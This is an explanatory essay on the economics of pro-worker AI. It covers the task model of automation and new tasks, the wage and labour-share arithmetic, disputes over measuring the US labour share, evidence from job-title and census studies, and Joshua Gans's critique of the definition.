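# Pro-worker AI policy and its objections: labour share, wages and new tasks

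## What pro-worker AI means and the model of tasks behind it

Pro-worker AI is artificial intelligence that makes people's skills worth more in the labour market, rather than doing their work in their place. The phrase also names a policy aim, because its advocates want governments to push companies to build more of this kind of AI. The term comes from three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and David Autor, best known for his work on how computers changed jobs.

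The policy memo *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2023) described two paths for generative AI. On one, firms automate work, displace skilled staff and monitor the remaining workers more closely. On the other, AI gives nurses, teachers, electricians and plumbers the information they need to do more expert work. The memo's stated goal was "new occupational tasks and new capabilities for workers", which included "leveling workers up". Its evidence came from three studies of early AI tools, two of which found that the least skilled gained most. In a customer-service operation, novices with an AI assistant reached in three months a proficiency that had previously taken ten months.

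In February 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson set out the idea more fully in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution. They defined a technology as pro-worker if it raises the value of people's skills and expertise by widening what workers are able to do. They also proposed nine directions for policy, from tax reform to antitrust, and were less positive about levelling than they had been in 2023. Critics have found the definition hard to pin down, and the economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, doubts that anyone knows what it covers.

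The definition depends largely on the meaning of "expertise". Skills, as the term is used here, are broad abilities such as analytical reasoning or dexterity. Expertise is the narrower know-how that a particular task requires, such as welding, translating or wiring a building. It earns good pay only if someone needs it for valuable work and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both work to prevent fatal collisions, but in the United States guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days at most, while a controller needs years of classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

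The scarcity of workers' know-how therefore matters as much as its usefulness. The authors grant that a tool that let anybody do anything without training would have many virtues, but it would not count as pro-worker under their definition, because it would make everyone's know-how abundant.

### Who does which task

To work out which technologies raise the value of expertise, the three economists use a way of modelling production that labour economists have developed over roughly the past two decades. Older models assumed that every new technology made workers or machines more productive across the board. In those models an industrial robot can only be better capital, which raises everybody's wages, and that is hard to reconcile with what happened to welders.

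In the task model, a task is a unit of work that people or machines must do to produce something. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a handbook chapter that gives the model in its current form, uses the smartphone as its example. People or machines must design the phone, make the chip, battery and screen, assemble the parts, check the result, and ship and sell it. The economy's output, Y, requires all such tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The chapter sets λ below 1, which makes tasks complements, so a firm that doubles its assembly capacity gains little if design does not keep up.

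Each task then goes to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Suppose an electrician costs $50 an hour and lays 100 metres of cable an hour, or 50 cents a metre. A robot would replace the electrician on this task if it laid cable at 40 cents a metre, but not at 60 cents. If electricians' pay rose to $65 an hour, the 60-cent robot would be worth buying too. So the division of work depends on both what machines can do and what people cost.

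Add up all the tasks that one group of workers holds, giving more weight to those that take more labour, and the result is that group's task share, written Γ_g for group g. The group's wage follows from it:

w_g = (Y / L_g)^(1/λ) × A_g^(1 − 1/λ) × Γ_g^(1/λ)

Here w_g is the group's wage, L_g the amount of labour it supplies, and A_g its general productivity across tasks. A group earns more when the economy produces more per member of the group, and when the group holds a larger share of the tasks. When λ is below 1, the exponent on A_g is negative, so becoming more productive lowers a group's wage if nothing else changes. This is because the group produces more of its own tasks than the rest of the economy has use for, and the price of those tasks falls. But higher productivity also raises total output, which raises the wage, so the net effect can go in either direction.

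### Displacement and productivity

Automation, in this model, means that machines become the cheaper way to do tasks that people were doing. It moves the wage through two channels. The displacement effect is the loss of demand for workers whose tasks have gone to machines, which appears as a fall in Γ_g. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour of all kinds when cheaper production lets output grow, which appears as a rise in Y. For a small change the two combine simply:

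percentage change in w_g = (1/λ) × (percentage change in Y − percentage of the group's tasks lost)

If λ is 0.5 and a group loses 2% of its tasks, its wage falls by about 2% when output rises by 1%, but rises by about 2% when output rises by 3%. Wages rise in both cases for groups that lose no tasks.

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. A robot that lays cable for 49 cents a metre displaces as many electricians as one that does it for 5 cents, but it adds almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and it is the worst case for workers.

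This simple formula leaves out what displaced workers do next. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo call the version behind it the "no-ripples economy", because no group in it can take over another group's tasks. If groups can take over each other's tasks, electricians who lost cable-laying to robots compete for other jobs, such as maintenance or general construction, and push down pay there. The electricians then lose less than the formula implies, and workers whose own tasks were not automated also lose some pay.

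With or without ripples, automation raises wages on average, in proportion to its contribution to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. This assumes that markets are competitive, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that firms can buy as much capital as they like at a constant cost. Economists usually defend the last assumption, called elastic capital supply, as a description of the long run. If machines are scarce instead, part of the gain goes to their owners.

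The chapter also applies the model to American data on the pay of 500 groups of workers, defined by education, gender, age, race and birthplace, from 1980 to 2016. A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation saw its wage fall by 12% relative to other groups, while a group that gained 10% in new tasks saw its relative wage rise by 8.5%. The method cannot detect a gain that automation brought to everybody, so these estimates alone do not show whether the groups that lost tasks became poorer in absolute terms.

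### The labour share

Group wages add up to something simpler. The labour share, s, is the fraction of income, in an industry or a country, that workers receive as wages and benefits. Since it equals total pay divided by output, a little rearranging gives

w = s × (Y / L)

where w is the average wage, total pay divided by hours worked, and L is the total number of hours. The average wage is workers' share of output times output per hour. This is arithmetic, and it is true in any model.

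The task model explains what changes s. Autor (2026) presents the simplest version in a set of lecture slides, *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 1)*, with one kind of worker and λ equal to 1. All tasks lie along a line of fixed length 1 that ends at a point N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I and people do the rest, so the labour share is the length of the human part, N − I. Automation moves I up, which reduces the labour share. A new task moves N up, and because the line's length is fixed, an old task that machines were doing drops off the other end.

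In this version, automation can still raise wages, but always by less than it raises output per hour. Suppose the labour share drops from 60% to 57%. The average wage rises if output per hour grows by more than about 5.3%, and falls if it grows by less.

Measuring s is much messier than defining it. The headline US figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), whose *Estimating the US labor share* calculates it as compensation earned over a period divided by output in the same period. *Three Measures of Labor's Share* (Mullin, 2019) points out that the figure covers only nonfarm business, so it leaves out households, farms and government. On this measure, the share stayed around 62% from 1950 to 2001 and has fallen since. BLS (2026) put it at 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025, then the lowest in the series. A later BLS bulletin, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in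 second quarter 2026*, reports a new low.

Other measures put labour's share at different levels. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), Commerce Department figures put pay and benefits below half of gross domestic income, which would make 2026 the only such year since 1929. This measure counts only employees' compensation but divides it by the income of the whole economy, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite a fall in labour's share of national income from 58% in 1981 to 52% in 2016. Their 2016 figure is below the BLS series' record low of 53.8% nine years later because the two sources measure labour's share differently. Comparing levels from different sources is therefore misleading.

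The self-employed are the biggest difficulty in measuring the labour share. A plumber who owns a van and tools earns a single income that combines pay for work with a return on the equipment, and has no reason to separate the two. Statisticians therefore have to estimate the split, usually by assuming that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees. *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, a paper on the OECD's website, criticises this assumption as too simple and proposes matching the self-employed with employees of the same sex and similar age. Because the split is estimated, a real change in the mix of pay and profit among the self-employed may or may not show up in the measured labour share.

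Sources disagree about how much of the decline in the American labour share comes from the way BLS measures it. BLS (2016), summarising work by the economist Armenter, reported that its method accounts for at least a third and possibly half of the drop in the headline labour share. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* cites the economists Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, who attribute a third of the drop to the method, leaving a fall of a little over four percentage points between 1948–87 and 2010–12. It adds that two BLS researchers have published evidence against their findings. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Labor’s Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* is more sceptical of the decline and argues that the agency abruptly lowered the figure by switching methods in 2001, but BLS describes using a single method for the whole series since 1947.

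The dispute is more about how far the labour share fell than whether it fell. Armenter also calculated a measure that ignores proprietors' income, and it too holds steady until about 2001 and then drops. Some economists look only at corporations, whose accounts list wages and profits separately, but this leaves out a good part of the economy. As the Tax Foundation notes, every published estimate has to make an assumption about noncorporate business, and that assumption can change the trend as well as the level.

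The labour share also depends on whether pay is divided by gross or net output. Gross output includes what firms spend replacing worn-out equipment, which nobody can take home as income. Net output subtracts it. Suppose an economy produces 100, loses 15 to wear and tear, and pays workers 58. The gross labour share is 58% and the net share is about 68%. If firms then buy more software and computers, which go out of date quickly, wear and tear might rise to 18 while pay falls to 56. The gross share would fall by two points, but the net share would still be about 68%. The Heritage Foundation gives this as its other explanation for the headline decline.

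To keep the mathematics simple, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo assume that capital wears out within the period in which firms make it. They define the labour share as a share of gross output, and all output net of the cost of machines goes to workers in their model. When they write that automation lowers the labour share, they mean that more of the economy's output goes into making machines. No class of capital owners gets richer in the equations, so the claim that a lower labour share enriches capital owners needs an argument from outside this version of the model.

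### Five types of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson use the model to sort technologies by how they change the allocation of tasks. Most of their examples come from the electrician's trade. All five types raise output per hour, so the verdicts depend on the table's other columns.

| Type | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand stripper | Up or down | About unchanged | Ambiguous |
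| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | About unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Up for entrants, often down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Yes, unambiguously |

Labour-augmenting technology makes workers better at tasks they already do. A powered cable stripper, for example, lets an electrician finish a job sooner. Whether electricians benefit depends on how much more work customers order when installation gets cheaper. If they order a great deal more, electricians do well. If buildings need only so much cable, the same work takes fewer hours and the price of each job falls. The negative exponent in the wage equation represents this second case, which arises when tasks are complements,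 and most of the benefit then goes to workers in other trades.

How capital-augmenting technology, which makes machines better at what they already do, affects workers is less settled than the table implies. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call the effect ambiguous, since a better wire stripper may lower the price of installation faster than it raises the amount that electricians install. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo find that such technology raises the wages of every group, and that it also raises the labour share when λ is below 1. In their handbook chapter, machines have tasks of their own, so making those tasks cheaper raises demand for everything people do. The wire stripper is a tool that electricians use, so it affects the price of their own work. "Ambiguous" is therefore a fair description of the effect on electricians but a rather pessimistic one for workers in general. The two results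 are compatible because, as an endnote in the Hamilton Project paper explains, particular workers can lose from better machines even while labour as a whole gains.

Automation is the only type of technology that the authors rule out as pro-worker. The cable-installing robot takes the task away from electricians, so they will not install any of the extra cabling that lower prices bring in. It also makes their knowledge of the job worthless, and they carry that loss into whatever they do next. The labour share always falls in the industry concerned. But the authors accept that automation can raise wages through lower prices and higher output, so a technology can fail their test and still leave most people better off.

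They also distinguish between automating tasks that require special knowledge and automating tasks that don't. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed the word processor, which saved them typing. But they earn their living from stories, and in 2023 they went on strike partly because AI threatened to make story-writing cheap.

Expertise-levelling technology lets less expert workers do tasks that used to require experts. With a pulse oximeter, for example, a technician can read a patient's blood oxygen in moments. Before the device existed, one person drew blood, another analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. The task is the same, but more people can now do it. The technicians gain, but the people who did the work before lose some of their scarcity unless they can move up to harder cases. Applied strictly, this category includes much of what the 2023 memo presented as good news,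 such as the call-centre novices who caught up quickly.

Real tools rarely fit a single category. The electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric has built an AI assistant that summarises data from factory machinery, drafts maintenance recommendations and translates the reports for clients. Engineers who use it reportedly finish their reports in half the time. The drafting and translating look like automation, and the time saved is labour augmentation. If the assistant also lets a junior technician diagnose faults that once needed a senior one, that is levelling. If it lets technicians at any level tackle problems that none of them could before, that is a new task. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect the net effect to favour workers but have no wage data to test this.

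The remaining kind of technological change is task creation. Office buildings once needed little beyond power and telephone lines. Ethernet, fibre-optic cable and heating systems that sense whether a room is occupied required far more cabling, and more complicated kinds, so buildings needed electricians who could plan, install and maintain it. This expertise was new, so it did not reduce the value of anyone's existing expertise. In the wage equation, the group's task share Γ_g rises, and so does output. Because the group spreads its hours over more tasks, it avoids the problem that arises with labour-augmenting tools, where workers oversupply the same tasks.

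The authors distinguish new work from more work. Amazon added more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery. "Amazon warehouse picker" was arguably a new occupation, but people could learn it quickly, so the pay was low, and automation now threatens many of those jobs.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say that task-creating technology "creates only winners". The formula in the handbook chapter does not guarantee this, because it corrects for the number of tasks in the economy. Each new task shrinks the weight of all the old ones in total output. For the group that gets the new work, the gain in task share outweighs this effect. A group that gets none of it gains only if output grows faster than the number of tasks.

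## The strongest case for favouring new tasks over automation

If new tasks are the one kind of technology that reliably helps workers, it is tempting to conclude at once that governments should promote them. Several claims stand between the two. A government also has to believe that AI could develop differently, that companies won't take the better path unprompted, and that the result justifies the cost. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson defend all of this in their Hamilton Project paper. Their argument comes down to six premises:

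1. Technologies differ in what they do to workers.
2. New tasks raise both pay and the labour share.
3. The mix of automation and new tasks is a choice.
4. Markets choose too much automation.
5. Policy can improve the mix.
6. The gain to workers is worth any output forgone.

The three economists conclude that governments should favour new tasks over automation when deciding where to direct additional effort. They still support efficiency improvements and say that nothing is fundamentally wrong with automation.

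### What each premise has to establish

Premise 1 has to hold for technologies that raise output by the same amount. If every technology that raised output by 1% also raised everyone's pay by 1%, a government could back the technologies that raised output most and ignore how each one changed tasks.

Premise 2 requires new tasks to leave workers with more buying power than they would otherwise have had, not just more than other workers. The premise is also stronger than the conclusion requires, because someone who cares about living standards needs only the half about pay, and someone who cares about how a country divides its income needs only the half about the labour share.

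Premise 3 requires only that some of the effort now going into automation could go into new tasks instead. The authors' best illustration is a pair of existing tools. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, explains how to remove a grease stain and checks the finished job. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. The authors guess that the two tools use similar technology and differ mainly in what their designers wanted.

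Premise 4 requires an explanation of why profit-seeking firms would end up with the wrong mix of automation and new tasks. The leading explanation is that a firm may automate well-paid jobs to avoid sharing its profits with the people who do them. Premise 5 requires that officials can tell task-creating technologies from automating ones, and can encourage the task-creating ones without doing more harm than good.

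Premise 6 is partly a value judgement. Defending it requires weighing workers' gains, and the social and political harms of automation, against whatever output a country gives up. It also requires showing that favouring new tasks is better than the obvious alternative of letting automation proceed, taxing the winners and compensating the losers.

Not all six premises are necessary. Premise 3 follows from premise 5, because policy can change the mix only if the mix is not fixed. Premise 3 is still worth stating separately, since a critic who thinks that technology follows its own course will reject it before considering policy.

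The case needs only one of premises 4 and 6. If firms automate so much that they reduce total output, which the authors think can happen when firms are trying to avoid high wages, correcting this would raise output. Premise 6 would then be unnecessary, because no output would have to be given up. If markets instead get output exactly right, a government could still accept slightly less output in return for better-paid workers. The argument would then rest on premise 6 and would not need a market failure.

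Without premise 5, the conclusion holds only as advice to companies, unions and research funders. The argument needs premise 1 and at least half of premise 2, because without them there is no reason to prefer new tasks.

### Equal productivity, unequal effects

Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone monopoly AT&T replaced its switchboard operators with mechanical switching, city by city. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that the number of operators in a city fell by 50 to 80% within a decade of the change. Better headsets would also have made the telephone network more productive, but nobody would expect them to eliminate most of the operators' jobs.

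The task model quantifies this contrast by measuring how far a technology shifts demand away from a group of workers for each 1% it adds to their productivity in the affected work. For a tool that makes workers better at their existing tasks, the shift is 1 − λ, where λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For automation it is 1/π, where π is roughly the proportion of the task's cost that the machine saves. With λ at 0.5 and π at 30%, demand shifts by 0.5% in the first case and 3.3% in the second. If the machine saves only 5%, automation's figure rises to 20%. The figure grows without limit as the saving shrinks, which is why "so-so" automation does so much damage relative to its productivity gain.

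Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo used their full model of the American economy to make a version of this comparison. They imagined three technologies, each affecting only workers who had not finished high school, and scaled each to raise economy-wide TFP by 1%. Average pay rises by 1.5% in all three cases. Automation cuts the affected workers' pay by about 22% and raises college graduates' pay by 8%. A technology that makes the same workers better at everything raises both groups' pay by about 2%. One that makes them better only at tasks they already do cuts their pay by 2% and raises graduates' pay by 2.6%. The cut from automation is so large partly because these workers do a small share of the economy's work, so machines must take over much of that share to raise TFP by 1%. All these figures depend on the model's assumptions.

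Most evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo cite studies from Denmark, France and the Netherlands in which firms that adopted robots had lower labour shares and fewer people in routine jobs. Autor and colleagues also link technology adoption to a falling labour share in many settings, but they mention what they call prominent counterexamples.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) provides another test by comparing eight decades of new job titles with patents, sorting inventions into those that automate an occupation's tasks and those that complement what it produces. It calls the second kind "augmentation", a looser use of the word than the "labour-augmenting" technology of the task model, which only speeds up existing work. Occupations that saw a lot of one kind tended to see a lot of the other, but augmentation raised demand for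 the occupation's workers while automation lowered it. This is strong support for premise 1, because the two effects appeared in the same occupations, where a cruder measure of "exposure to technology" would have combined them.

### What happened to 500 groups of workers

For premise 2, the most detailed evidence on pay is Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo's study of American workers from 1980 to 2016. They compared how the hourly pay and working hours of 500 demographic groups changed between the 1980 census and surveys from 2014 to 2018. They then used a regression to test whether groups that lost more tasks to automation did worse and groups that gained more new tasks did better.

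No one records which tasks have been automated, so the economists had to infer them. They first estimated how much of each industry's fall in labour share was associated with its use of robots, specialised machinery and specialised software. These technologies account for about half of the differences between industries in how far labour share fell. The economists then assumed that the lost tasks came from routine jobs, and divided each industry's losses among groups of workers according to their share of its routine work. On this measure, the average worker's group lost 19% of its tasks over the period. Groups without a college degree lost 20 to 30%, and graduates lost very little.

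New tasks were even harder to measure, so the economists used new job titles as a stand-in. They took these from lists that the economist Jeffrey Lin had compiled from the 1977 and 1991 editions of the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2000 census. For each list, they calculated the share of titles that were new in each of 300 occupations. A group that earned half its pay in an occupation with 10% new titles, and the other half in one with none, would score 5% for that list. A group's total is the sum of its scores on the three lists. The average total was 22%, and better-educated groups had higher totals.

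This method assumes that a new title means new work and not a new name for old work. It also counts every title equally, however many people hold it, and spreads each occupation's new tasks evenly among its workers. The groups' scores depend on their occupations in 1980, 1990 and 2000. A group that was doing well for some unrelated reason might have moved into occupations with many new titles, and the method would then wrongly attribute its gains to those titles. The economists repeated the exercise with every group fixed in its 1980 occupations and found similar results.

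With both automation and new tasks in the regression, the economists estimate that relative pay fell by 12% for a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation and rose by 8.5% for one that gained 10% in new tasks. Hours fell by 8% for the group that lost tasks and rose by 26% for the one that gained them. The regression needs both measures because the groups that lost the most tasks also gained the fewest new ones. If it leaves out automation, new tasks seem to raise pay by 23%.

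The pay result holds up fairly well when the economists account for other explanations. Depending on the controls, 10% more new tasks goes with a 5 to 15% rise in relative pay. The lowest estimate, which controls for productivity and markups in each industry but not for education or gender, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Comparing groups with the same education and gender gives about 12%.

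The result for hours is much weaker. The 26% shrinks to between 6 and 9% after controlling for education, gender and industry shifts, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Much of the original effect seems to arise because educated people both worked more and gained more new titles. Automation's effect on hours grows with the same controls, so the evidence that automation reduces hours is stronger than the evidence that new tasks increase them.

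According to the chapter's introduction, automation and new tasks together explain 67 to 84% of the differences in how groups' pay changed. The 84% is the fit of the whole regression, including controls for education, gender and industry, which add only 4 to 6 percentage points. The two task measures contribute the other 78 to 80 points, still a large amount for two variables, and automation accounts for about 50 of those points.

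These are all relative effects, since the method cannot detect changes that affected every group equally. Suppose automation raised everyone's real pay by 15% by making goods cheaper, and also lowered welders' pay by 12% compared with everyone else's. The regression estimate would be the 12% relative loss, whether the general gain was 15% or zero. Likewise, the 8.5% for new tasks could mean that some groups' pay rose while other groups' pay stayed the same, or that the other groups' pay fell.

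These regressions also don't test whether new tasks raise the labour share. Their outcomes are pay and hours, and their automation measure has falls in the labour share built into it. That half of premise 2 depends on the task model, in which work moves back from machines to people, and on the long-run record of the labour share.

### From relative to absolute pay

To estimate absolute pay, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo put their measures back into the task model and used it to calculate the general gains that the regression couldn't measure. They also estimated how far displaced workers push down pay elsewhere. A group that loses demand for its work bears about 45% of the impact, and other groups that compete for the same tasks absorb the rest.

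| Change, 1980–2016 | Share of pay differences between groups that it explains | Effect on average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 55% | +4.4% |
| New tasks | 9% | +7.1% |
| Other productivity growth within industries | 7% | +15.4% |
| Markups (the gap between prices and costs) | 1% | −3.9% |
| All four | 72% | +23.0% |

Automation brought a modest average gain but large absolute losses for less educated workers. Compared with no automation, pay was 4.3% lower for high school graduates and 8.1% lower for people who had not finished high school, while it was 17.6% higher for college graduates and 22.9% higher for postgraduates. New tasks raised pay for every group, though they widened inequality a little. Before allowing for competition between groups, the gains ran from 5.3% for people without a high school diploma to about 10% for college graduates.

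This is about as good a result as the pro-worker case could hope for. Over 36 years, new tasks added more to average pay than automation did, with far less disruption. They slightly reduced total output, because production needed fewer machines, yet they raised the amount people could consume by 7%. Anyone who applies premise 6 to these estimates should therefore count output net of the machines, or new tasks will appear to have caused a loss that consumers did not experience. A government that favoured new tasks over automation would still give up part of automation's 4.4% gain.

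The weak point is the assumption about how much each new task adds beyond its cost. For automation, the economists assumed a saving of 30%, based on estimates for industrial robots in factories. They had no estimates for new tasks, so they used 30% again for symmetry, though they think the true figure is probably higher. The average gain in pay from new tasks is proportional to the assumed figure, so halving it would cut the gain from 7.1% to about 3.5%, below automation's contribution. The calculation therefore estimates the size of the rise in average pay but cannot prove that new tasks cause one, because the rise follows from the assumption that they are worth more than they cost.

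In the model, the four changes together should have raised average pay by 23%, but real pay, adjusted for the changing make-up of the workforce, rose by about 5%. The economists suggest that departures from the competitive labour market their model assumes may have held wages down.

### Two puzzles in the estimates

The economists point out two further problems themselves, one of which they call the missing technology puzzle. Since 1980 the American workforce has become much better educated, which, all else equal, should have reduced graduates' pay relative to everyone else's. It rose instead, so demand must have shifted towards graduates by much more than the change in wages suggests. Automation explains about 14.5% of that shift, new tasks 2.1%, and industry productivity and markups together another 1.5%, which leaves roughly 82% unexplained. The chapter's headline figure of 67 to 84% is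 a share of the change in wages, which was much smaller than the shift in demand because the growing supply of graduates held down their relative pay.

The incidence puzzle is that the estimated effects are larger than standard theory predicts. If λ is 0.5 and people work about 0.5% less when their pay falls by 1%, then a 1% fall in demand for a group's work should reduce its pay by at most 1% and its hours by at most 0.5%. The regressions give falls of about 1.25% in pay and 1.4% in hours. Different values could explain the fall in pay, but no plausible values explain the fall in hours.

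Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo suspect that both puzzles arise because real labour markets are not competitive. Some workers earn a wage premium, or rent, which is pay above what they could get in their next best job. When automation destroys such jobs, workers lose the premium, and some who would gladly have kept the old job at the old wage stop working. If so, automation is worse for workers than the basic model implies, which would strengthen the case for new tasks. Alternatively, the groups that lost tasks may also have suffered from something else, such as a general decline in the places where they lived, in which case the estimates overstate the harm from automation. The economists' earlier work allowed for Chinese imports, offshoring, minimum wages and union membership without much change in the results, so the rival explanation would have to be something less obvious.

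### Tracing new job titles

A separate line of research studies new work directly. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles, which it uses to sort people's descriptions of their work into occupations. When enough people report a job that isn't on the list, the Bureau adds it. It added "artificial intelligence specialist" in the 2000 edition and "cybersecurity analyst" in the 2018 edition. Some additions, such as "drama therapist" and "conference planner", have nothing to do with technology. Researchers can compare successive editions to date the arrival of new kinds of work.

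*New Frontiers* did this for 1940 to 2018. Its best-known result, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite, is that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. On this evidence, new work is central to how the labour market adapts, and a country that produced none would soon have a very different labour market.

The figure has limits. Public census files give only broad occupations, so researchers have usually had to estimate how many people in each one hold new titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they assume that 5% of its workers do new work. A title that has just appeared counts for as much as one that thousands of people hold. A large number of new titles also doesn't show that new work raised anybody's pay, or that the people doing it would otherwise have been out of work.

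In a 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues removed much of the guesswork by matching the words people wrote on their forms to the nearest title in the index. They used the 1940 and 1950 censuses and confidential surveys for 2011 to 2023. On this direct count, about 18% of workers in the recent surveys held titles that had appeared since 1970. The six-in-ten figure covers a longer period, so both could be right, in which case around four in ten of today's workers hold specialties that arrived between 1940 and 1970. The direct count may be too low, since someone who writes only "engineer" will match an old title however new the job.

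Where new work appears in the labour market matters at least as much as how much of it there is. From 1940 to 1980, it appeared in roughly the same parts of the labour market as existing jobs. Automation was advancing in factories and offices, but factories also gained new skilled work, such as operating numerically controlled machine tools, and offices gained new clerical work, such as transcribing Dictaphone recordings. After 1980, automation kept removing production and clerical jobs, but new work moved to the two ends of the pay scale. Much of it was in professional, technical and managerial occupations that usually require a degree. Less educated workers found new work mainly in low-paid services.

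The most serious qualification to premise 2 is that new tasks may raise pay on average and still do little for the people whom automation displaced. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson accept this, and say that new work since 1980 has mostly failed to open new paths for displaced workers without degrees. *New Frontiers* also found that the damage automation does to labour demand has grown over the past four decades, while the boost from augmentation has not. Advocates of steering see that imbalance as the reason to act. But "more new tasks" is too vague a goal, because a policy could achieve it and leave former machinists and clerks no better off.

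### What new work pays

The 2026 paper also tests the idea that new work pays well because it requires scarce know-how. The NBER digest *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) reports that people in new work earn about 1.8% more than people in older work with the same demographic profile, occupation, industry and county. The newest job titles, from 2000 to 2018, pay nearly 5% more, while titles from the 1970s pay slightly less than work that already existed. The premium for new work connected to technology is about four times that for other new work.

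The 1.8% premium is smaller than the 8.5% from the study of 500 groups, but the two numbers measure different things. The 1.8% is the gap between two people in the same detailed occupation, so it leaves out any gain from moving into a better occupation. It may also partly reflect selection, since ambitious people might both seek out new jobs and earn more in any job.

To deal with selection, Autor and colleagues followed individuals from the 1940 census to the 1950 one. People who had done new work in 1940 earned more ten years later than others with similar earlier wages, whether or not they were still in new work. This suggests that they had learned something of lasting value. However, the researchers could link only about 35% of workers between the two censuses, and the 1950 census understated earnings so badly that they dropped the lowest tenth in each occupation.

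The fading premium fits the idea that know-how pays well only while it is scarce. A single burst of new tasks would therefore help only for a while, and a lasting gain depends on a steady supply. The premium shows that new work pays better than comparable old work, but this can be true whether or not average pay rises, so it is limited evidence for premise 2.

Another difficulty is that access to the premium is uneven. In the recent surveys, the share of people doing new work was 2.9 percentage points higher among holders of advanced degrees than among high school graduates, and it was also higher among the young. A companion paper by the economists Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Pascual Restrepo finds a similar pattern for technologies. They traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements, and found that 57% of the jobs connected with a technology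 require a degree when it is new, compared with 34% eighty years later.

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo argue that this life cycle can explain why graduates pulled ahead. The number of new technologies rose from 25–30 a year before 1970 to nearly 250 in the late 1980s, then fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. When they model this wave, graduates' pay advantage rises by 32% between 1980 and 2010 and then levels off, much as it actually did. But Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, using their own model, attribute most of the growth in that advantage to automation. The two explanations can overlap, but they can't both account for most of the rise. If the life-cycle explanation is better, a policy that sped up the arrival of new work could widen the pay gap between graduates and everyone else for decades before it narrowed.

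Advocates of pro-worker AI could answer that AI might create new expert tasks for people without degrees. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suspect that its potential is greatest for these workers, in trades, care work and personal services. So far that hope is based on what the tools could do, and the record since 1980 mostly goes against it.

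## Which technologies count as pro-worker

A government that wanted more expert work for people without degrees would need a way to recognise the tools that create it. Acemoglu and colleagues define such a tool as one that both expands what workers can do and makes their expertise more valuable. Gans argues that these two requirements conflict.

Gans starts from Autor's own point that expertise pays well because it is scarce. But a tool that expands workers' capabilities usually lets more people do something well, so the price of that ability tends to fall. A technology that meets one half of the definition will therefore often fail the other. Gans adds that workers' total pay could fall too, much as an industry's total profits fall when competitors break up a monopoly.

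Whether total pay falls depends on how far the wage drops. Suppose 100 technicians earn $50 an hour, 100 other people earn $20 in other jobs, and a new tool lets all 200 do the technicians' work. If the wage settles at $40, the technicians lose $10 each, the newcomers gain $20 each, and total pay rises from $7,000 an hour to $8,000. If the wage settles at $30, total pay falls to $6,000. The wage will fall less if customers buy much more of the service as it gets cheaper.

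Autor had already recognised this problem. *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) lists making expertise "too" abundant among the ways an innovation can hurt workers. But a few months earlier, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) had presented the spread of expertise to more workers as the opportunity that AI offers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) left the words about capabilities out of the definition when they summarised their Hamilton Project paper in *Building pro-worker AI*. The shorter definition avoids the conflict but includes some odd cases. For example, it would cover software that locked uncertified mechanics out of an engine's diagnostic system, which would make certified mechanics more valuable without helping anyone to do more.

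The longer definition is still coherent, because a technology can expand capabilities in two ways. It can let people who already have some know-how do more with it, which raises demand for that know-how, as Ethernet did for electricians. Or it can spread the know-how to more people, which raises the supply. The price of the know-how falls only if supply grows faster than demand. Even so, the definition excludes a lot, including tools that make workers better at their jobs and tools that let less skilled people do expert work, both of which Gans thinks most people would count as pro-worker.

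Gans's best argument against such a narrow definition is schooling. Teachers give people a skill they lack, as an expertise-levelling technology does. When few people could read and write, those few benefited greatly, and universal education ended their advantage. Gans can't recall anybody saying that this made education bad for workers.

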